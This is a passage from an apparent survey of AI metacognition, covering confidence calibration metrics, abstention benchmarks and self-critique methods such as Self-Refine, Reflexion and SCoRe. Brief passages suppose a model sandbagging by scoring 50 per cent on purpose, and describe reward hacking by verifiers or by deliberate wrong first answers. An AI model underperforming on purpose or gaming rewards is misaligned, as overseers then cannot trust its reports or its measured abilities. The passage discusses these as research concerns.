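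With Perlis's autocircumscription, an agent can prove its own ignorance in many such cases. Suppose that an agent's axioms are "Pat has wings" and "everything that flies has wings", and that it also knows that Opus is not Pat and does not fly. To check whether it has concluded that Opus has wings, the agent replaces "has wings" with "is Pat or flies". The axioms become "Pat is Pat or flies" and "everything that flies is Pat or flies", which are both true. But "Opus has wings" becomes "Opus is Pat or flies", which is false, so if the original axioms are consistent, they can't imply that Opus has wings. The agent can then record that it has not concluded that Opus has wings, without concluding that he has none.

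This doesn't conflict with the work of Gödel and Löb, because the agent uses an enlarged theory to reach a result about what its original axioms imply. It also doesn't solve the undecidable problem. The method works only when the agent can find a suitable replacement and show that the axioms hold under it.

An agent that can't establish whether it believes something can leave the question open. David Israel, who also contributed to the work at SRI, proposed replacing Moore's strong principles with a weaker one: if an agent believes p, it does not believe that it doesn't believe p. Under this principle, a robot might have no opinion about whether it knows a phone number, but if the number is among its beliefs, the robot cannot believe that it isn't.

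## Estimating confidence in one's own answers

The agents in these logics either hold a belief or lack it, but people who ask a language model medical or legal questions need an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, so that they know which answers to check. There are several ways to get this estimate, only some of which involve the model reporting on itself.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

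Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer. The second reports 90 per cent confidence in each right answer and 60 per cent in each wrong one.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. We sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

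ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. The first system has a single bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. The second has a gap of 0.1 for its right answers and 0.6 for its wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first system scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores a perfect 1.

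The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (q − a)²

Lower scores are better. The first system scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.08.

The second system is much more useful because its confidence shows which 20 answers to reject, even though its ECE is worse. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) uses a similar pair of models to argue against judging confidence by ECE alone. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than an inability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with enough marked answers could learn to read the second system's 90 per cent as 100 and its 60 per cent as 0, but relabelling can't show which answers are wrong when a system always gives the same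 number.

Researchers often calibrate confidence scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one confidence estimate from 0.125 to 0.039. That estimate had the lowest ECE before scaling, but several others had a lower ECE afterwards. Comparisons of raw ECE can therefore depend more on the scale a method uses than on the information its scores contain.

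### Meta-d′

AUROC depends partly on how hard the task is. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that the evidence a system has for its answer also limits how well it can judge that answer. A system with clear evidence can get a high AUROC even if it uses that evidence poorly when rating its confidence. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on noisy evidence.

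Meta-d′ applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Let H be the share of positive reviews that the system calls positive, and F the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. Its sensitivity on the task is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If H is 84 per cent and F is 16 per cent, the two values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the system's confidence ratings. If the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, known as the M-ratio, is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available evidence.

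Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks of at least 10,000 sentences each. The models judged whether a phrase was positive, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected much of the evidence but not all. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks while the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Someone using only AUROC would have concluded that these models judge themselves better on some tasks than on others.

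The M-ratio doesn't fit open questions such as "who painted this?", because they have no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. Cacioli used it on trivia questions in an earlier version of the same paper, then found that this forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. The current version instead measures how much knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For four small open models, the reduction was between 15 and 30 per cent on one set of trivia questions.

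Cacioli also had to correct the marking. An automatic scorer had rejected many right answers given inside a longer sentence, including 53 per cent of those from one model. After the correction, the Mistral model fell from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was. Every measure in this section depends on correct marking, and errors like these affect wordy models more than terse ones.

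### Five methods on the same questions

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared several methods of estimating confidence on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had no way to know the answer. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

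| Source of the confidence estimate | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier that reads the answer | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
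| Stated confidence after training for calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Every method did worse on at least one measure when the questions changed, and most did worse on both.

### Output probabilities

Software can estimate confidence by averaging the probabilities, or log probabilities, that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This takes almost no extra computation. Cacioli found that this method had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.85 on trivia questions.

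These numbers measure how likely the model was to write those particular words, not how likely the words are to be true. If there are many good ways to phrase an answer, each may have a low probability. A reasoning model can give its final answer a high probability even if the reasoning was bad, because once the chain of reasoning has reached "so the answer is 42", the model is almost certain to write 42. Damani and colleagues give this as the reason for the high ECE in the table. On HotpotQA, the probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method in the table.

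Reading these probabilities doesn't count as introspection. The model computes them to generate text, and software outside the model interprets them as confidence. The model could have an internal signal that corresponds to them, but this method doesn't show whether it can use that signal to evaluate its own answers.

### Stated confidence

Another way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study from Anthropic, Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that it was correct. The results were encouraging across a range of tasks. They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the estimates on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

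*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews later research which found that the confidence numbers models state change with the wording of the request. The numbers also tend to be round, and Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78 per cent of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model with ordinary training was right 63 per cent of the time. Its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are the scores it would get by claiming 100 per cent confidence every time.

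A model's stated confidence may also express something other than its chance of being right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Across several models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma models, altering the activations associated with stated confidence changed how often they abstained.

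Of these methods, asking the model for its confidence is the most likely to involve introspection, since the model at least produces a statement about itself. Kumaran's results suggest that this statement can reflect a real internal state, how ready the model is to stick with its answer, and still be a poor guide to accuracy. But the stated confidence could also depend only on how hard the question looks.

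### Agreement among repeated samples

Because software draws each token at random, a model may answer the same question differently each time. If we ask it twenty times and it gives the same answer eighteen times, we can take 90 per cent as its confidence. Answers can agree despite different wording, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, so some versions of this method group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

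Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing, but it can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of each. A version of DeepSeek was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, the model answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, so at least five trials gave the same wrong answer.

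Comparing a model's sampled answers can identify guesses that vary, but not errors that the model repeats. It also multiplies the computation for each question by the number of samples. The method isn't introspection, because anyone who can send the question several times can count the matching answers without knowing the model's internal state.

### Probes trained on activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. They collect many answers, mark them right or wrong, and record the activations at a fixed point, such as the last token. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a linear probe:

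P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w contains a learned weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the answer is right, but it could do well just by recognising hard questions, which a reader of the question could also do. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, so the difficulty is identical. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to a simple measure of difficulty when the probe compared answers to different questions. The probe could still use them to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, so they carried some information about the particular attempt.

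Results differ on whether probes beat simpler methods. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a linear probe was far better calibrated than stated confidence on four sets of factual questions. In Damani and colleagues' comparison, the probe had a low ECE on HotpotQA but an AUROC of only 0.55, and its ECE rose to 0.38 on other datasets. A probe learns patterns that mark right answers to its training questions, and those patterns may not hold for other questions.

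As an outside instrument, the probe can establish that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it when it talks about itself. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tries to connect that information to the model's stated confidence. It uses the probe to score the model's past answers, writes those scores into the text as the stated confidence, and trains the model on the result. The retrained model then states well-calibrated confidence without the probe, but it inherits the probe's failure to detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

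### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues instead trained the model to state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

R = a − (q − a)²

As before, a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p. The expected penalty is then p(1 − p), which leaves an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² increases with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

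Some other penalties would damage accuracy. The logarithmic score, for example, also encourages honest probabilities, but a model whose best answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for giving that answer and stating 50 per cent confidence. It could raise its reward to 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

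The Brier version reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed (63.0 to 62.1 per cent). On the other datasets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still substantial. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

The reward depends on how well the model's stated confidence matches whether its answer was correct, regardless of how the model arrived at that confidence. A model could earn it by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as a teacher might learn this by observing a pupil. The separate classifier in the table, which receives only the question and the written solution, came close to the trained model on HotpotQA but fell further behind on other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a single model can use the representations behind its answer when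 it judges that answer, but they did not test this directly.

### Forecasting success before trying

An agent often has to decide whether to take on a task, so it needs to forecast its success before it has an answer to judge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such forecasts in three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

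In one experiment, researchers showed language models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for the probability of solving each in one attempt. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before making its forecast. The models then attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models generally weren't better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

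The second experiment added rewards and penalties. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code. Half of the contracts were beyond its ability, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. The model could see all its earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 continued to accept nearly as many as before and made roughly nothing.

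Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious but no better at predicting which contracts it could fulfil. The caution helped because its predictions already distinguished them to some extent. Barkan and colleagues also found that all the models' choices were approximately rational given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high and stayed above 50 per cent on average even after repeated failures.

In the third experiment, the models tried to repair faults in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and updated their forecast of success after every call. The final forecasts distinguished successes from failures significantly better than those made after the first call in only four of the ten models. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, then rose slowly on the others too. Reasoning models did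 no better than the rest.

Overconfidence can limit what a badly behaved AI can do. A model that wanted to hide its abilities by scoring exactly 50 per cent on a test would have to know which questions it could get right. If it overestimated itself, it would fail some of the questions it meant to pass and score suspiciously low.

### Tests without a stated confidence

Because animals can't report how sure they are, researchers test their confidence by letting them decline difficult trials. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea into a Delegate Game. To maximise the team's score, the model either answers each question it receives or delegates it to a teammate whose past results it has been shown. A model with a usable estimate of its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

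Ackerman compared the models' choices in the game with whether they had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length. Across 17 models and four question sets, the remaining correlation between choices and correctness never exceeded 0.3 (1 is perfect). It was higher in more recent models.

A low correlation could mean that a model has a poor internal signal or that it makes poor use of a good one. To distinguish these possibilities, Ackerman also compared the choices with how spread out the model's answer probabilities had been in the first test. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, which suggests that some models act on an internal signal of uncertainty. However, the visible signs of difficulty often influenced the choices at least as much, and models sometimes misread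 them. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although their accuracy on those was above average.

Some models also have habits that hide any ability they have to judge their own answers. GPT-5 had a strong bias against delegating, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

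In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must choose a different one without seeing the earlier answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared the results with a control in which the model is told only that its response was lost. After allowing for changes in the control, the best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Ackerman could rule out simpler strategies, such as picking at random or choosing an implausible option.

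Servajean and Servajean tested whether models adjust to risk. When warned that wrongly giving one of the two possible answers would be dangerous, the models usually became more reluctant to give it. GPT-5 did so in all three tasks. This is the right response to a warning, and a model can make it without stating its confidence.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model's estimate that its answer is doubtful helps a user only if the model reports the doubt or declines to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had the same breadth of knowledge: 38.8 per cent of each model's responses matched the reference descriptions. But Llama gave false responses to 30.0 per cent of questions and Gemma to 58.7 per cent, because Llama abstained more often. Models can also abstain too often. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini both declined about half of the questions.

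The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tracks this behaviour in the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The benchmark also reports a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was roughly 57 per cent, because those wrong answers made up that share of the 21 per cent of questions it didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent. Artificial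 Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

The best models have improved greatly in a year. When the benchmark first appeared, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero and the leader scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current version is harder for most models.

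The hallucination rate shows how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so we also need its accuracy to know how often it misleads people. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of zero. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to every question that it now declines or answers only in part, its rate would rise to 100 per cent without any new mistakes, because its only remaining failures would be wrong answers.

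Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess so much because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is at least as good however small p is. A model that answers "I don't know" when unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses, and developers who train for high scores will favour guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

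They propose telling the model in the question to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain, while one that is 95 per cent sure would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and should answer.

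The arithmetic shows what such tests reward, but how much of models' guessing comes from this has to be measured. Some evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who found that training with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward increased a model's average ECE on unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. The model was already very overconfident before this training, so the reward can't be the only cause.

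Some influential rankings have begun to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10 per cent of the weight in its overall index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to a low hallucination rate. Developers who want to rank highly in that index now have a reason to teach their models when to decline to answer.

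## Critiquing and revising one's own work

A model with low confidence in its answer can withhold it, or look for mistakes and try again. Whether the second attempt is better depends largely on where the criticism comes from. A failed software test gives the model new information, whereas the model's own evaluation of a draft may repeat the draft's mistakes.

### Language agents as cognitive architectures

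A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it has to store whatever an agent needs to remember. Sumers and colleagues describe that software in a framework called CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), which borrows many of its parts from systems such as Soar. For each call, the software builds a prompt from part of working memory, then saves the useful parts of the model's reply back to working memory.

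An agent can also have the same kinds of long-term memory as Soar: episodic (experiences), semantic (facts) and procedural (skills). Its skills are stored partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier for an agent to rewrite its code than to add a fact or an episode, because new code could introduce bugs or subvert the designers' intentions.

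External actions affect the world, for example by moving a robot or sending a message. Internal actions work on memory. The agent can retrieve something from long-term memory, call the model to reason about what is in working memory, or learn by writing to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose and evaluate possible actions, then carries one out and observes the result.

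In this framework, an agent critiques itself by reasoning about its own output. The critique goes into working memory, where later steps can use it, much as Soar's rules can use the record of an impasse. But Soar records an impasse only when its decision procedure is stuck, whereas a critique is text generated by the model, which can report a fault that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Self-Refine

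Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model as author, critic and editor:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The program sends the draft back and asks for feedback. The prompt contains examples of good feedback, which point to a specific passage and suggest a concrete change.
3. The program sends the draft and the feedback back and asks for a new version.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt, until the feedback indicates that the work is finished or the program reaches its limit of four rounds. In one example, the model writes a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Its feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The next version uses the formula.

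Revising its own work helped GPT-4 on several tasks. Its revised replies in a dialogue won 74.6 per cent of comparisons with its first drafts, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent. But its accuracy in mathematics barely changed, rising from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematical solutions was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. The gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 percentage points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

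The quality of the feedback matters too. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback.

Some of the gains may have come from poor first prompts. One task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran it with the original prompts, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. They then moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt. The first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

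### Reflexion

Self-Refine improves a single piece of work, whereas the agent in Shinn, Berman and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023) attempts a task repeatedly and takes notes between attempts. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the trace and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. This reflection is stored in memory, and the actor reads it before trying again. The memory usually holds only one to three reflections to keep the prompt short.

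In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug beside a lamp on desk 1, but took the mug elsewhere to look for a lamp. It tried twice to switch on a lamp at desk 2, which had none. It then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

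That diagnosis was wrong, since the agent took the mug first again and still succeeded. It was helped by the note about where the lamp was. A reflection can therefore improve the next attempt even if it is wrong about why the last one failed.

The evaluator in these household tasks could be very simple. One version triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of attempts. After 12 rounds it was 22 percentage points ahead of an agent that retried after failures without writing reflections, which is good evidence that the reflections helped. But on a simulated shopping site, where an agent has to try many different searches, the reflections did not help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts without improvement.

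For programming tasks, the agent writes up to six tests, runs its program on them and reflects on any failures. Running the code provides outside feedback, but the tests come from the model itself. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the method raised accuracy from 80 to 91 per cent. On another set, MBPP, accuracy fell from 80 to 77 per cent. The tests were much less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval.

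Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tried it on 50 difficult problems in the programming language Rust:

| Runs its own tests | Writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, and its edits did damage. Each eight-point difference represents only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best.

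### Revising without outside feedback

For question answering, Reflexion's evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. Huang and colleagues argued that such experiments said little about self-correction, because a user who already has the correct answer doesn't need the model. They let models review and revise their answers twice without any outside feedback. The percentages of right answers were:

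| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, school arithmetic | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The GPT-4 and Llama-2 results come from samples of 200 questions, so a two-point drop is only four questions. But no model improved on either test, and none of three wordings of the request for feedback helped GPT-4-Turbo.

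When the program stopped revising as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. These questions are multiple-choice, so even random guesses would raise accuracy, because the program never changes a right answer.

Revision should also be compared with other uses of the same computation. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses, this method scored 83.0 per cent on school arithmetic, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2 per cent.

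### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose a model gets 75 per cent of its answers right. A critic flags 30 per cent of the wrong answers, and the model corrects 40 per cent of those. The critic also flags 10 per cent of the right answers, and the model makes 80 per cent of those wrong.

- Repaired: 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.03
- Spoiled: 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.06

Accuracy falls from 75 to 72 per cent, even though the critic is three times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. In general, if a is the original accuracy, d and f are the shares of wrong and right answers that the critic flags, and r and s are the shares of flagged answers that the model repairs and spoils, then

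new accuracy = a + (1 − a) × d × r − a × f × s

One reason for the loss is that there are three times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. Also, when a question has only one right answer, changing that answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer may only produce another wrong one.

The same critic would help a weaker model, one that is less than 60 per cent accurate. At 60 per cent, the repairs and the damage cancel out, and at 95 per cent, revision would reduce accuracy to 88 per cent. So as a model improves, it needs a critic with fewer false alarms to keep revision from making its work worse.

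In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) told Gemini 1.5 Flash that there might be an error in its solution and asked it to correct any error. On competition mathematics, the model corrected 4.6 per cent of all its answers but changed 15.8 per cent from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent.

### Training a model to revise: SCoRe

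Kumar and colleagues trained a model on examples of successful corrections, but its accuracy after revision was still only 41.2 per cent. Every example showed a wrong answer becoming right, so the model had no examples of leaving a right answer alone. Adding some stopped most of the changes from right answers to wrong ones, but the model then hardly corrected anything.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, had a similar result. A model can earn the reward in training by giving the best first answer it can and never revising it.

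Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model gets a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This forces it to learn to improve on them. In the second stage it gets a reward for both answers, plus a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus is positive if the model corrects a wrong answer, negative if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise.

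| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition mathematics | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers repaired (share of all problems) | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answers spoiled (share of all problems) | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, revision lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, and after training it raised the score by 4.4. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, which accounted for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point change. Repairing more wrong answers accounted for the other 1.2. In programming, most of the improvement came from repairs, which rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent of problems, while spoiled answers fell from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent.

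With a large α, a model could in theory receive more reward by giving a wrong first answer on purpose and then fixing it than by answering correctly both times. First-answer accuracy in mathematics rose, which suggests that the model didn't learn to do this.

SCoRe also did better than majority voting for the same amount of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and revising each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

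Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, on problems whose answers a program could check. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer reasoning models still sometimes abandon a correct answer if they keep thinking.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify* proposes that a model should assess the difficulty of a task and choose a strategy before it writes anything. The paper cites an experiment in which models that started with a poor approach lost nearly 20 per cent in accuracy and seldom recovered, but it doesn't test its own proposal.

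### Training a model to check its own proofs

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, and a mathematical proof may have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*) therefore trained a model to judge proofs. Before this training, their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and predict its score. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if they had fatal ones. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the listed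 faults exist and justify the score. When they included that checker's judgement in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, by the checker's own rating.

Next, they trained the proof-writing model to follow each proof with an assessment of it. If the output has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of predicted score) × (quality of assessment)

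A model gets no reward for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, but it gets 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model can therefore raise its reward by finding and fixing faults before it submits a proof.

The trained model can also distinguish its better proofs from its worse ones. It wrote and revised 32 proofs for each of a set of problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, then picked the one it rated highest. The chosen proofs scored significantly better than the average of the 32, although the scores came from the researchers' own verifier.

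Human experts graded the contest results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, using a great deal of computation, including 64 separate checks of each candidate proof. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

This is strong evidence that training can make self-criticism useful, at least in a field with clear standards. Once trained, the model can judge its own work without outside feedback, but it learned to do so from a verifier that had learned from mathematicians.

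### When the author and the judge share a mistake

Checking a proof 64 times helps most if the checks can fail independently. Suppose a judge catches half of all flaws. If its checks are independent, five of them will all miss a given flaw only about 3 per cent of the time. But if half of the flaws come from a false belief that the judge shares, and it always catches the others, its errors are correlated, and 64 checks will catch the same half of the flaws as one.

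DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier could have learned from some false labels during training. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs automatically, counting a proof as correct if repeated checks found no valid fault, so a proof would be mislabelled if every check missed the same fault. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and the contest marks also suggest that such shared mistakes were not common.

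Using a different model as judge should help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Shakarian describes a method that trains several other models on the same task and learns which of their disagreements indicate an error in the main one. But models trained on the same data may still agree on a wrong answer.

A model may also favour its own writing, which would make it unreliable at comparing that writing with others' work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models such as GPT-4 tended to rate their own summaries above other writers' when people considered the summaries equally good. The models could also recognise their own text better than chance, and those trained to recognise it better showed a stronger preference for it.

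Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat the same error differently depending on who appears to have made it. He placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. For instance, if the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected the mistake, but if the same statement was in its own reply, it simply stopped there. He calculated a "blind spot" for each model:

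blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80 per cent of users' errors but 28 per cent of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65 per cent, because the second rate is 65 per cent lower than the first. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training.

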